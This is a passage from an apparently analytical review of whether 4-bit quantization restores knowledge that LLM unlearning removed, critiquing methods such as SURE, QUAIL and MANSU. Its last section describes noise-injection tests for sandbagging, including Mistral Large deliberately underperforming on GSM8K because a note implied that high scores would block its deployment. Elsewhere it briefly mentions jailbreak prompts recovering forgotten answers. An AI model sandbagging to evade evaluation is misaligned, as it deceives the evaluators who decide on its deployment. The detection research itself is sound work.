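| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.19% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.19% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.00% |

The 100% figure is not direct confirmation, because it does not describe the models that Mishra and Mehreen scored for recovery. It assumes a single scale for the full range of weights in the model, which makes each bin 0.268 wide. Typical weights in a model of this size are around 0.01, so nearly all of them would share one or two stored values, and the model would not work. For their recovery scores, Mishra and Mehreen used a standard library that sets separate scales for small parts of the model.

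The 8-bit row is also a problem for the bin argument. If 99% overlap were enough to bring knowledge back, 8-bit rounding should restore a lot of it, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no recovery at 8 bits on the same dataset. This is probably because their 8-bit bins were much narrower, but then the overlap table can't explain their 4-bit result either.

### Does the retain constraint force small updates?

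Sadhu and colleagues argue that small updates are unavoidable for any method that spreads its changes over the whole model. Their Proposition 1 gives a limit on the change to each weight:

|Δθᵢ| ≤ √( 2ε_r / (|C| · F̄_C) )

Here Δθᵢ is the change to weight i, C is the set of weights that unlearning may change, and |C| is the number of weights in C. ε_r is the largest rise in the retain loss that the developer will accept. The diagonal Fisher information of weight i, Fᵢ, is the squared slope of the log-probability of a retain-set answer with respect to that weight, averaged over the retain set. F̄_C is the average of Fᵢ over all the weights in C, and it measures how sensitive the model's retain-set predictions are to those weights.

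Near a minimum of the retain loss, moving weight i by Δθᵢ raises the loss by about ½Fᵢ(Δθᵢ)². If all the weights in C move by the same amount Δθ, the total rise is ½ · |C| · F̄_C · (Δθ)². Requiring this to be at most ε_r and solving for Δθ gives the bound. For a fixed tolerance ε_r, the more weights move, the less each can move.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Sadhu and colleagues use values of 8.03 billion weights, a tolerance of 0.02 and an average sensitivity of about 1. This gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 380 times smaller than their bin width. Updates could reach the bin width only if unlearning changed no more than about 57,000 weights, or seven in every million.

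The proposition has three weaknesses. First, the formula limits the size of an evenly spread update, not the change to each weight, because a weight with low sensitivity can move much further than the average. Second, it adds up the effects of the weights as if they were independent. Third, the numerical result depends heavily on the sensitivity of 1. The product |C| · F̄_C is the average squared length of the gradient, so the bound is √(2ε_r) divided by a typical gradient length. A sensitivity of 1 implies a length of about 90,000, whereas developers of large models commonly cap the gradient at a length of 1 during training. Gradients for single answers are longer than the capped batch averages, but a length of 100 would still raise the limit to 0.002, which is more than the width of a narrow bin.

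The formula treats weights as independent, so it can underestimate the damage an update does. In Sadhu and colleagues' own gradient-ascent run, the update of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ was within the limit and the formula predicted a rise in retain loss of only 0.006, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Billions of tiny changes can do great damage if they push the model's outputs in the same direction. The updates in these experiments are small because the learning rates are low and the runs are short, and the proposition does not prove that they have to be small.

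### A tiny update can still change a stored value

Rounding undoes a small weight update unless the update carries the weight across a bin boundary. With bins 25 wide, a weight of 12.4 rounds to 0, but adding 0.2 takes it past the boundary at 12.5, and it rounds to 25. A weight of −12 also rounds to 0, and still does after rising by 24. An update as large as the bin always changes the stored value, as Sadhu and colleagues correctly state in a lemma, but there is no minimum size. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a change must exceed the bin width to show up after rounding, and later, in their example, that it must exceed 12.5, which is half the bin width.

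Whether rounding undoes an update depends on where the weight starts within its bin. Suppose weights are spread evenly across a bin of width Δ, and an update raises each by a smaller amount u. Only the weights within u of the upper boundary cross it, so the probability of crossing is u/Δ. Each weight that crosses changes its stored value by Δ, so the average change is (u/Δ) × Δ = u, the same as before rounding, but it is concentrated in a few weights. For Sadhu and colleagues' gradient-ascent run, with bins of 0.001, this calculation predicts that up to one stored value in about 800 will change, or some 10 million in the whole model.

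Real weights aren't spread perfectly evenly, so the rule gives the right order of magnitude at best. Dividing Mishra and Mehreen's mean change of 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ by their 8-bit bin width predicts that 0.18% of weights will change bins, but the measured share was 0.81%. In this case, the rule overestimates how much of the update is lost.

The scale can also change. In Zhang and colleagues' example, if unlearning raised the largest weight from 200 to 208, the bin width would increase from 25 to 26. Every nonzero stored value in the block would then change slightly, even for weights that unlearning had not changed.

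The mistaken threshold also affects how researchers measure whether updates survive. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, define a bin-change fraction as the share of edited weights whose stored value differs after unlearning. In their table for Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, however, they count updates of at least half a bin and treat smaller ones as lost. By that count, the fraction is 0.7% for GA_GDR, 0.9% for NPO_GDR and 5.6% for their own method, which updates only selected layers.

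The same table implies a much higher fraction. It gives the median GA_GDR update as 0.31 of half a bin, or about 0.16 of a full bin. At least half the weights would therefore have a crossing probability of 15% or more, so at least 8% of stored values should change, about eleven times the reported 0.7%. For the layer-selective method, the median update is 1.18 times half a bin, so more than half of its updates must exceed half a bin, but the reported fraction is 5.6%. The two columns cannot both be right unless they cover different sets of weights.

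Storing weights in a 16-bit format also rounds them, which provides another check on whether rounding simply deletes updates smaller than half a step. The common format bf16 keeps about eight significant binary digits. Neighboring bf16 values are 0.00006 apart for weights between 0.0078 and 0.0156, a range that includes the average weight size of 0.009 in the layers Sadhu and colleagues examined. The gap is 0.00012 for weights twice as large. The average gradient-ascent update in their experiment was about one fiftieth of the smaller gap, so if rounding simply deleted such updates, storing the model in bf16 would have undone most of the unlearning before testing. But the low biology score they reported after unlearning came from the bf16 model.

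Part of the update survives in weights close to zero, where bf16 steps are finer, and part survives as occasional jumps in larger weights. Mishra and Mehreen's measurements are consistent with this. Most weights did not change, and the others changed by one or a few bf16 steps on average.

### The signal and the error in a row of weights

If rounding preserves the average update, it is less obvious why forgetting should fail. A simple illustrative calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, suggests one answer.

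Suppose one row of a weight matrix has 4,096 weights and every input is +1 or −1. The row's output is the sum of each weight times its input. Suppose also that unlearning moves every weight by u in the direction that raises this output. This case is favorable but not unrealistic, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so an update learned from a text tends to align with the inputs that text produces. Before rounding, the update raises the output by 4,096u.

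Rounding the row uses bins 0.001 wide at 4 bits and one sixteenth as wide at 8 bits. The shift stays the same on average, but it now comes from a limited number of jumps between bins, so it varies somewhat at random. Rounding also adds an error to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.29 bin widths. These errors are as often positive as negative, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is 64 here. The table shows the results for an update about the size of Sadhu and colleagues' and for one about the size of Mishra and Mehreen's.

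| Update per weight | Precision | Stored values that change | Average shift in output | Spread of the shift | Rounding error in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 4 bits | 4 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 0.000001 | 8 bits | 66 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.00003 | 4 bits | 123 | 0.123 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 0.00003 | 8 bits | 1,966 | 0.123 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With the smaller update, only 4 of the 4,096 stored values change at 4 bits, an overlap of 99.9%. The outputs of the quantized target and unlearned rows still differ by 0.004 on average, as they did before rounding, although the bin argument implies that the two rows are identical. But rounding adds an error of about 0.018 to both outputs, more than four times the difference between them. At 8 bits, the difference is more than three times the error.

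A small update can matter at 8 bits but be lost in the rounding error at 4 bits, even if its average effect is the same at both. This reproduces the contrast between 4 and 8 bits without rounding cancelling the update.

Mishra and Mehreen found that verbatim memory rose from 0 to 24.4 after 4-bit rounding, against 36.2 for the quantized target model. By the table's figures, the larger update should have survived, since its effect at 4 bits is nearly seven times the rounding error. The assumption of perfect alignment is probably unrealistic, because one update has to work for thousands of different passages and the retain term opposes it. If only a tenth of the shift remained for a given input, it would be 0.012, below the 4-bit error but still about ten times the 8-bit error. A real model also has many rows and layers, in which errors can cancel or build up, so the table shows which quantities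 to compare but does not predict any score.

### Canceled, or drowned in error?

Rounding can therefore negate an update's effect in two ways. It can cancel the update by returning the weights to the values they would have had without it. Or it can leave much of the update in place but add a larger error that masks its effect. The forgotten text might return in both cases, but only cancellation depends on the old and new weights sharing bins.

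The NEWS results in Zhang and colleagues' experiments look as if rounding cancelled the unlearning update. After 4-bit rounding, the target model scores 34.2 on verbatim memory, and three of the four methods with a retain term score 33.2, 33.8 and 34.1. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to bring all three so close to the target. Also, where unlearning has lowered the model's output for the correct next word, random error should lower it further about as often as it raises it.

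On BOOKS, the quantized GA_GDR model regained most of its answers to questions but little verbatim text, so it clearly differs from the quantized target model. Either rounding cancels some parts of an update and not others, or question answering and verbatim recall tolerate different amounts of the remaining update.

Sadhu and colleagues' gradient-ascent result is harder to reconcile with cancellation. If an update nearly 700 times smaller than a bin rounded to zero, NF4 should have returned biology accuracy to about that of the quantized original model, which was probably not far below 76%. Accuracy rose only from 26% to 31%. The update sizes are also weak evidence for the bin argument, although Sadhu and colleagues present them as support. Gradient ascent on all the weights made the smallest changes, and quantization restored 5.0 points. The version restricted to three layers made larger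 changes, and quantization restored 2.7 points, but that version had also removed much less accuracy. Quantization restored about 10% of the lost accuracy in the first case and 12% in the second, so the results give no sign that the smaller update was easier to undo.

Comparing the studies also suggests that an update's size relative to the bins does not decide the outcome. Mishra and Mehreen's average update was at least 25 times larger than the one in Sadhu and colleagues' full-model run, yet rounding reversed far more of its effect. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the models and tests differ.

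The target models provide a further test because they also learned the forget set through fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Measured against the retrained model at the same precision, 4-bit rounding removed 58% of the verbatim memory that fine-tuning had added on NEWS, but only 16% on BOOKS. Rounding can therefore weaken an ordinary fine-tuning update considerably without canceling it. Unlearning on NEWS used the same rate for twice as many epochs, yet rounding reversed nearly all of its effect for three of the four methods. The difference may again be due to fine-tuning using more text.

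Zhang and colleagues also tested GPTQ, where a single weight that crosses a boundary changes the adjustments to the columns that follow, so some of their weights may cross too. The quantized target and unlearned models should then share fewer stored values than under simple rounding, yet recovery on NEWS was almost the same. This suggests that recovery does not require the two models' weights to fall in exactly the same bins, though nobody can be sure without the overlap figures for GPTQ.

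Random error alone doesn't explain why whole passages come back, so drowning can account for these cases only if the forgetting is more fragile than the knowledge. The forgetting might depend on many small changes working together across layers, while the memory of the text is strong enough to survive the same error. If so, any other disturbance of similar size should also revive the text, whether or not it moves weights back toward their old values. Researchers have tried disturbances of matched size on refusal training.

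Existing measures of whether an update survives rounding do not separate the two explanations. *DAQ* scores quantized models by how often each weight's change keeps its sign and by the cosine similarity between the intended change and the change after rounding. For the smaller update to the 4,096-weight row at 4 bits, measured against the unrounded original weights, barely more than half the signs would be right and the cosine would be about 0.003, where 1 means the same direction. By those measures the update looks destroyed, even though its average effect on the output is intact. Bin overlap has a related problem because it counts how many stored values changed but does not measure the combined effect of those changes.

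A more direct test would be to quantize the target model to get Q(W), add the full-precision update U, and run Q(W) + U at 16 bits. This model has the target model's rounding error but keeps the whole update. If it no longer recites the forget set, the text returned because rounding had cancelled the update. If it still recites the text, the rounding error can bring the text back even when the update is intact. The test needs only the two sets of weights and no further training.

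## Can unlearning be made to survive quantization, and at what cost?

Some unlearning methods keep most of their effect after 4-bit rounding. The clearest success comes from raising the learning rate and training only a few parts of the model, though this also reduces the model's general ability somewhat. Most of these methods are based on the bin argument, the idea that rounding erases weight updates too small to move a weight into a different bin. Larger updates do tend to survive rounding, as expected, but in one set of experiments updates far smaller than a bin also survived almost completely.

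### SURE: a high learning rate in a few modules

Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair called SURE (saliency-based unlearning with a large learning rate). A higher learning rate moves each weight further, but using it on the whole model damages general ability and can bias the model toward the retain set. SURE therefore trains only the modules most relevant to the forget set, where a module is one part of a layer, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. It gives module i the score

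sᵢ = ‖gradient of L_forget with respect to the weights of module i‖

calculated once on the target model. Modules that score above a threshold are trainable and the rest stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5 to 20 times the rate in their main experiments.

The table shows their results on BOOKS. Arrows run from full precision to 4 bits.

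| Method | Verbatim memory at 4 bits, without SURE | Verbatim memory with SURE | Forget-set questions with SURE | Retain-set questions with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA_GDR | 17.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 4.8 | 49.3 → 46.2 |
| GA_KLR | 75.6 | 16.6 → 16.4 | 25.3 → 28.4 | 46.5 → 35.5 |
| NPO_GDR | 66.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 31.2 → 24.4 | 46.1 → 43.2 |
| NPO_KLR | 70.9 | 17.6 → 16.1 | 37.8 → 36.9 | 49.4 → 34.9 |

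Verbatim memory no longer returns with any of the four methods, but results on forget-set questions vary. At 4 bits, NPO_GDR with SURE scores 24.4 on these questions, almost the same as the quantized retrained model's 24.1. NPO_KLR with SURE no longer recites Harry Potter, but it scores 36.9 on questions about it, about the same as the 36.8 of the quantized target model, which had not undergone unlearning.

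SURE also lowers retain-set scores at 4 bits, by 6 to 10 points for the two GDR methods and by about 16 for the two KLR methods. Its effect on general ability is harder to judge, because the target model scores only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, so a loss would barely show. Adding SURE to GA_GDR lowers its score from 6.7 to 0.0 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and from 35.1 to 0.2 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The 0.2 may be a fraction printed among percentages, since 20% would be close to guessing and 0.2% would be far below it. NPO_GDR with SURE has no comparable loss on either test, which makes it the best of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

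SURE's success doesn't show whether quantization undoes unlearning by returning weights to their original bins or merely by adding random error that masks small updates. SURE should work in the first case because larger updates move more weights into new bins, and in the second because larger updates are bigger relative to the same error.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters offer another way to train at a high learning rate. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* froze the target model's weights, trained LoRA matrices in every linear layer at a rate of 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴, and merged them into the weights before rounding. Restricting the update to a low rank should let the model tolerate larger steps. LoRA's scaling constant can enlarge the update further.

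With NPO_GDR on BOOKS, 4-bit rounding lowered the adapter version's verbatim memory from 22.7 to 20.3 and its retain-set score only slightly, from 59.7 to 58.1. With GA_KLR, verbatim memory and the forget-set question score stayed near zero, but the retain-set score fell from 62.2 to 50.3.

These results are a poor test of the repair, because the problem never appeared in the comparison models. The paper's comparison models had all their weights fine-tuned, using the same four methods with a retain term on both MUSE datasets, and verbatim memory did not rise after 4-bit rounding in any of the eight cases. Some of the models had forgotten very little to begin with. For example, GA_GDR on NEWS still scored 52.2 on verbatim memory, against 56.9 for the target model, and the adapter version was little better at 46.5.

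In all eight cases, rounding lowered the retain-set score, which measures the models' other abilities, by less with adapters than without them. For NPO_GDR on BOOKS, the drop was 1.6 points with adapters and 9.9 without. But the adapters sometimes lowered the score before rounding. For NPO_KLR on BOOKS, they reduced the full-precision score from 60.3 to 41.8. The paper includes no tests of general ability outside MUSE.

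### QUAIL: a margin on the outputs

Mishra and Mehreen tried to build resistance to rounding into the training loss. Their method, QUAIL, compares the logits of the unlearned model with those of the target model on forget-set text. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If z_k is the target model's logit for token k, z′_k is the unlearned model's, and K is the number of tokens, the extra loss is

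(1/K) · Σ max(0, Δ_q/2 − |z′_k − z_k|)

Mishra and Mehreen set Δ_q to 1, so the loss penalizes any logit that has moved by less than 0.5. They argue that moving a logit that far requires weight changes large enough to cross quantization bin boundaries.

That doesn't follow, because many tiny weight changes in the same direction can also move a logit by 0.5. Adding 0.5 to every logit would also reduce the loss to zero without any forgetting, because every probability would stay the same.

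The results on NEWS don't show a benefit either. Mishra and Mehreen tried ten settings with the extra loss. Verbatim memory after 4-bit rounding ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, and only one setting scored below plain GA_GDR's 24.4. They highlight a setting with almost no privacy leakage at full precision, but rounding raised that model's verbatim memory from 26.1 to 35.0, close to the quantized target model's 36.2, and returned its privacy leakage to the target model's value.

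Mishra and Mehreen also tested QUAIL on tweets labeled as true or false. At full precision, the unlearned models scored higher on the memorization measure than the target model, so there was no forgetting for rounding to reverse. They measured bin overlap only for plain GA_GDR, so it is unknown whether QUAIL made the weight updates any larger, and its failure is not evidence against the bin argument.

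### Training only selected layers

Ranjan and colleagues choose whole layers instead of modules. They score each layer by dividing the size of its forget-loss gradient by the size of its retain-loss gradient, which favors layers that respond strongly to the forget loss but matter little to the retain set. SURE considers only a module's response to the forget loss. Training starts with the highest-scoring layers and adds the next one whenever unlearning is still insufficient. The updates to these layers raise the forget loss, lower the retain loss and push the model's predictions on forget-set prompts away from the target model's.

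They tested it on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows their verbatim memory scores rescaled to 0 to 100, and the target model scores 58. The last column shows the share of trained weights that moved by at least half a 4-bit bin. LUNAR trains one matrix to redirect the model's internal activations toward those it has when it cannot answer a question.

| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Weights moved by half a bin or more |
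|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO_GDR | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 0.9% |
| LUNAR | 12.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 2.1% |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 2.8% |
| Layer-selective method | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 5.6% |

After rounding, the layer-selective model shows less memorization than the NPO_GDR model, but its memorization score still nearly doubles. Its retain-set score falls from 29.0 to 20.4 at 4 bits, a loss of almost a third of its utility. SURE does just as well at 4 bits with half the share of large updates.

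The 8-bit results also fit poorly with the bin argument. About two thirds of the rise in the layer-selective and NPO_GDR models had already happened at 8 bits, despite the much narrower bins. Zhang and colleagues' MUSE models showed almost no recovery at that precision.

These numbers may be unreliable. The original Llama model has the same four scores, to the last digit, on TOFU, NEWS, BOOKS and a fourth dataset. Its scores for reciting text and answering questions are also identical. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so exactly.

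Any gain from training only selected layers could come from where the updates are made. Freezing some layers doesn't automatically make AdamW take larger steps in the others, and Ranjan and colleagues used AdamW at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the same rate at which Zhang and colleagues' unlearning failed. The sensitivity test by Ranjan and colleagues supports this explanation, since training four middle and late layers lowered verbatim memory to 14.2, while training the first four lowered it only to 48.0. Location may also matter more than step size for KUDA, Fang and colleagues' method, which trained at the same rate and regained almost no verbatim memory on BOOKS.

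The optimizer whose unlearning best survived rounding in *Downgrade to Upgrade* shifts the weights slightly at random and uses the resulting change in loss to estimate which way to move them. This plausibly works because training repeatedly evaluates the model with slightly altered weights, which favors forgetting that survives small changes. That would help against rounding error even if the updates were no larger.

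### MANSU: pushing each update past a bin

The most direct attempt to act on the bin argument is MANSU (mechanistic-aligned null-space unlearning), by Sadhu and colleagues. They expect even an update concentrated in a few layers to be too small, so MANSU enlarges the changes after training. It has three steps:

1. *Find a circuit.* A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behavior. MANSU runs the model on 50 forget-set questions, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once with a wrong one. It then estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the difference in the output. The five feed-forward blocks whose incoming connections contribute most become the circuit.
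2. *Train only the circuit.* Gradient ascent makes the model forget, while a KL penalty keeps its predictions on general questions close to the original model's. Training skips the weights to which the retained answers are most sensitive, as measured by their diagonal Fisher information.
3. *Apply a floor.* If training moved a weight by less than 0.00084, MANSU increases the change to 0.00084 in the same direction. Weights that did not change stay where they are.

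The third step does almost all the work of making the updates large. Sadhu and colleagues list AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and at most 30 training steps, so a typical weight can move by no more than about 0.00003. The floor then makes that change at least 28 times larger. In effect, training decides only the direction in which each weight moves, and the floor decides how far. (An appendix describes the floor as setting small changes back to zero, but with these training settings that would undo nearly all the unlearning.)

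Even a change of 0.00084 is only about 70% of the width of the narrowest NF4 bin, so roughly 30% of the weights in such bins would keep the same stored value. In wider bins, a larger share would.

On the WMDP biology questions, MANSU lowered Llama's accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and NF4 rounding lowered it further to 39.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so before rounding the model still had 35% of its original advantage over guessing. MANSU had a smaller effect on Qwen, lowering its accuracy from 80.3% to 61.7%, or 58.1% after rounding.

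Ordinary NPO, which uses neither a circuit nor a floor, does almost as well as MANSU on the Llama biology questions, with accuracy of 44.3% before rounding and 42.3% after. On the chemistry questions, NPO lowered accuracy further than MANSU did, to 25.3% against 33.3%, though its MMLU score was about 5 points lower. On biology, NPO reduced accuracy by 32 points and MANSU by 33, although Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieves half of MANSU's forgetting.

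Accuracy fell after rounding in every MANSU run that Sadhu and colleagues report, and they conclude that NF4 amplifies the erasure. But their proof considers only weights that cross a rounding boundary. When the other weights are included, rounding leaves the average change roughly the same. Without a quantized original model for comparison, they also can't say how much of the fall in accuracy is ordinary damage from rounding.

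### What MANSU's ablations show

Sadhu and colleagues removed or replaced one part of MANSU at a time, again using Llama and the biology questions. Accuracy and MMLU scores are percentages. The last column is Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD), their measure of erasure.

| Version | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy after NF4 | MMLU | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 | 1.143 |
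| No floor | 51.3 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 1.091 |
| No protection of sensitive weights | 45.1 | 43.2 | 44.9 | 1.063 |
| Five random layers | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 0.743 |
| Layers with the lowest attribution | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 0.511 |
| Whole model, with floor | 69.7 | 71.0 | 44.3 | 0.672 |

The version without the floor is the most informative. If the listed settings are right, its updates are less than a thirtieth of the narrowest bin. According to the bin argument, rounding should have erased nearly all of them and returned accuracy to about 76%, but accuracy went from 51.3% to 50.5%. On the chemistry and cyber questions, accuracy without the floor rose only 0.4 and 0.3 points after rounding. The unlearning therefore survived without the floor, although Sadhu and colleagues treat this ablation as evidence that the floor protects unlearning from rounding, because accuracy fell less than it did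 with full MANSU.

Accuracy rose after rounding in only two versions, both of which had the floor. Large updates in the least relevant layers, or across the whole model, survived slightly less well than tiny updates in the chosen circuit. The rises are under 3 points and may be noise, but the results provide no evidence that an update must be as large as a quantization bin to survive.

Targeting random layers instead of the circuit made the model forget less, although what it did forget stayed forgotten after rounding. Sadhu and colleagues use this comparison to answer doubts in earlier studies about whether finding the right location helps unlearning. The 7-point difference in accuracy supports their view, but it comes from a single random choice of layers.

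It is uncertain how much MANSU reduces a model's general ability. Sadhu and colleagues report an MMLU score for full MANSU at least 10 points higher than for any other version, including the one without the floor, whose weights should be much closer to the original model's. In different places, they put MANSU's loss on MMLU at 3.0, 7.5 and 11.5 points. Their test of different floor sizes suggests that the largest figure is correct. As the floor rises from 0.0006 to 0.0010 and 0.0012, MMLU falls from 50.1 to 47.9 and 47.1. A loss of 11.5 points would put the standard version at 48.8, which fits these scores far better than the printed 57.3. If the loss is 11.5 points, MANSU reduces general ability by nearly three times as much as NPO does, for about the same amount of forgetting.

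### Circuit Attribution Divergence

Sadhu and colleagues proposed CAD as a way to tell erasure from suppression. They take the circuit found in the original model and repeat the attribution analysis after unlearning. If s_e is the contribution of connection e before unlearning and s′_e is its contribution afterward, then

CAD = Σ|s_e − s′_e| / Σ|s_e|

where both sums run over the connections in the circuit. A value of 0 means that nothing in the circuit changed. Sadhu and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as a circuit that unlearning has dismantled, and higher values as contributions that have changed sign.

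CAD does detect at least one kind of suppression. LUNAR trains a matrix outside the circuit, and its CAD on the biology questions is 0.041, although Llama's accuracy fell by 14 points. The circuit seems to work much as before, and something else changes the output.

High CAD values are harder to interpret because the formula measures how much the circuit changed, but not whether it became weaker or stronger. For example, if a connection contributes 2 before unlearning, its CAD is 1 whether that contribution falls to 0 or doubles to 4.

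Damage to the whole model also produces high CAD values. On the Llama biology questions, SimNPO has a CAD of 1.433 and GU+SimNPO, the version with retain-set protection, has 1.292. Both are higher than MANSU's 1.143, but the two SimNPO models score only 29.5% and 20.0% on MMLU, so they have lost far more than their knowledge of biology.

Sadhu and colleagues recognize this problem and add a second measure, the relative change in activations outside the circuit, which is 0.138 for MANSU and 0.870 for SimNPO. A low value suggests that the change was local, but a local change can still be suppression. The comparison also favors MANSU because MANSU edits the same circuit that CAD examines. The version that trained five random layers would probably have a lower CAD even if it had removed as much knowledge.

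For the five baselines that edit weights by gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the activation change inside the circuit equals CAD to three decimal places in all 40 cases. Sadhu and colleagues say that the two measures track the same effect, but such close agreement is hard to explain because one is based on activations and the other on attributions.

MANSU's result on the Qwen cyber questions is the clearest evidence that CAD doesn't measure lost knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 49.7%, even though CAD was 1.053, which is supposed to mean that the circuit has collapsed. Either the model has another way to reach the answers, or the circuit has changed without losing its function, and in both cases the knowledge remains.

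### Why surviving 4-bit rounding doesn't prove erasure

Relearning is a more demanding check. An experimenter briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the forget set, or on related text, and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a retrained model can learn it, some of it was probably still there. Sadhu and colleagues say that a model with an intact circuit should be vulnerable to a small amount of fine-tuning. Testing this would have been a natural way to validate CAD, but they report no relearning test for MANSU. Mishra and Mehreen report none for QUAIL, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* doesn't include one either.

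Ranjan and colleagues tested their layer-selective model with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's restrictions. The prompts recovered forgotten answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for ordinary prompts. The same attack succeeded 16.5% of the time against SURE with NPO. But prompts don't change the weights, so these results give little evidence about what further training could restore. In *RepSelect*'s tests, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as rounding did, so withstanding rounding may be easier than withstanding fine-tuning.

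Suppression can survive 4-bit rounding, because rounding tests only whether an update's effect is robust, whatever that effect is. If a developer trains a model to avoid a subject and makes the update large enough, the avoidance will survive just as the removal of knowledge would. Making an update larger may therefore only make the knowledge harder to reach. In Sadhu and colleagues' results, LUNAR lowered Llama's biology accuracy from 76.3% to 62.1%, and NF4 restored only 1.7 of those 14.2 points, even though CAD suggests that the circuit behind the answers was almost untouched. LUNAR does much worse under rounding in Ranjan and colleagues' TOFU experiment, so its suppression isn't always this durable.

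## Does adding random noise to the weights bring hidden abilities back?

Adding random noise to the weights can raise the scores of models that underperform on purpose, in some cases back to their normal level. Most of the evidence comes from models that were instructed to fail rather than trained to. Results on models trained to hide an ability range from large gains to none. Random weight changes also improve models that hide nothing, so a higher score under noise shows that a model can do better, but not why it scored lower without it.

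### The noise test

Tice and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) assume that noise will almost never improve a model already performing at its full ability, because random changes to trained weights mostly do damage. They also assume that in a sandbagging model, noise will sometimes disrupt the cause of the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. If both assumptions hold, a score that rises as the noise gets stronger would be a sign of sandbagging.

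Their test runs a benchmark at each of 100 noise strengths up to σ = 0.01, with five sets of random draws, so it covers about 500 noised copies of the model. The improvement ratio is

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any noised copy. They stop at 0.01 because the models become incoherent beyond it. Noise of that strength is about as large as the average weight in the Llama layers that Sadhu and colleagues measured.

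Tice and colleagues made models sandbag in three ways, the simplest of which was to prompt them for wrong answers. They told Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of multiple-choice questions wrong. They told the Phi-3 models to get "the vast majority" wrong, giving the good of humanity as the reason. The control was the same model prompted to answer accurately.

They also tested a DeepSeek model that Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked on mathematics and a Mistral-7B model password-locked on the WMDP questions. The control for each is the same model with the password in the prompt.

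In the last setting, Mistral Large is given a developer's note suggesting that a high score would prevent its deployment. It is never told to underperform, and the system prompt tells it to do its best. In the control, the note suggests that a low score would prevent its deployment.

For the prompted models, Tice and colleagues added noise directly to every weight. For the other two settings, they used a faster method, filling the two thin matrices of a rank-8 LoRA adapter with random numbers. They convert the direct noise strength σ to the adapter's with σ_LoRA = r^(1/4) · √σ, where r is the rank, but this relies on a scaling rule they assume without deriving. By their variance formula, the product of the two matrices has a standard deviation of rσ, eight times the nominal value, unless the software divides by the rank. The two methods gave overlapping results in a check on Llama-3-8B, but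 the noise strengths quoted for the adapter runs are still approximate.

### Results on prompted and password-locked models

The table shows some of their improvement ratios. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that require a written solution.

| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Control ratio | Sandbagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
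| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AI2 | Instruction | 1.000 | 2.737 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Instruction | 1.045 | 2.481 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | Instruction | 1.055 | 1.450 |
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Instruction | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Note about deployment | 1.075 | 1.515 |

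The sandbagging ratio is higher than the control ratio in all 24 comparisons that Tice and colleagues report. In the 20 that they repeated often enough to test, the difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A single set of noise draws covering the full range of strengths is usually enough to show the effect. It produced a sandbagging ratio above the highest control ratio 82% of the time overall and 58% of the time on GSM8K, where the share was lowest.

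They then trained a classifier to label a model as sandbagging or not from its improvement ratio alone. They tested it on each model in turn after training it on the others. Accuracy averaged 96% across models, compared with 87% for a simpler linear classifier. With one set of draws per ratio instead of five, accuracy fell to 85%.

These figures come from an easy version of the problem. Half the examples were sandbagging, and the other half were capable models trying to answer well. None were honest models that scored badly for some other reason, such as misunderstanding the answer format. An auditor with a disappointing score needs to distinguish such models from sandbagging ones.

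### Mistral Large and the developer's note

When given a note discouraging high scores, Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 GSM8K problems. Two copies with random noise added to their weights solved all 30. In the control, the model solved about 93% before noise was added.

Selecting the best of many copies can't explain this result. If noise had left the chance of solving each problem at two thirds, a copy would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts. With the control's 93% chance per problem, it would do so about once in nine attempts. The two perfect scores are therefore what we would expect if noise had restored some copies to roughly normal performance.

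The models' written reasoning supports this. Without noise, the model wrote that a correct answer might push it over the 5% threshold in the note and put its deployment at risk. The incentive never appears in the reasoning of the two copies with perfect scores.

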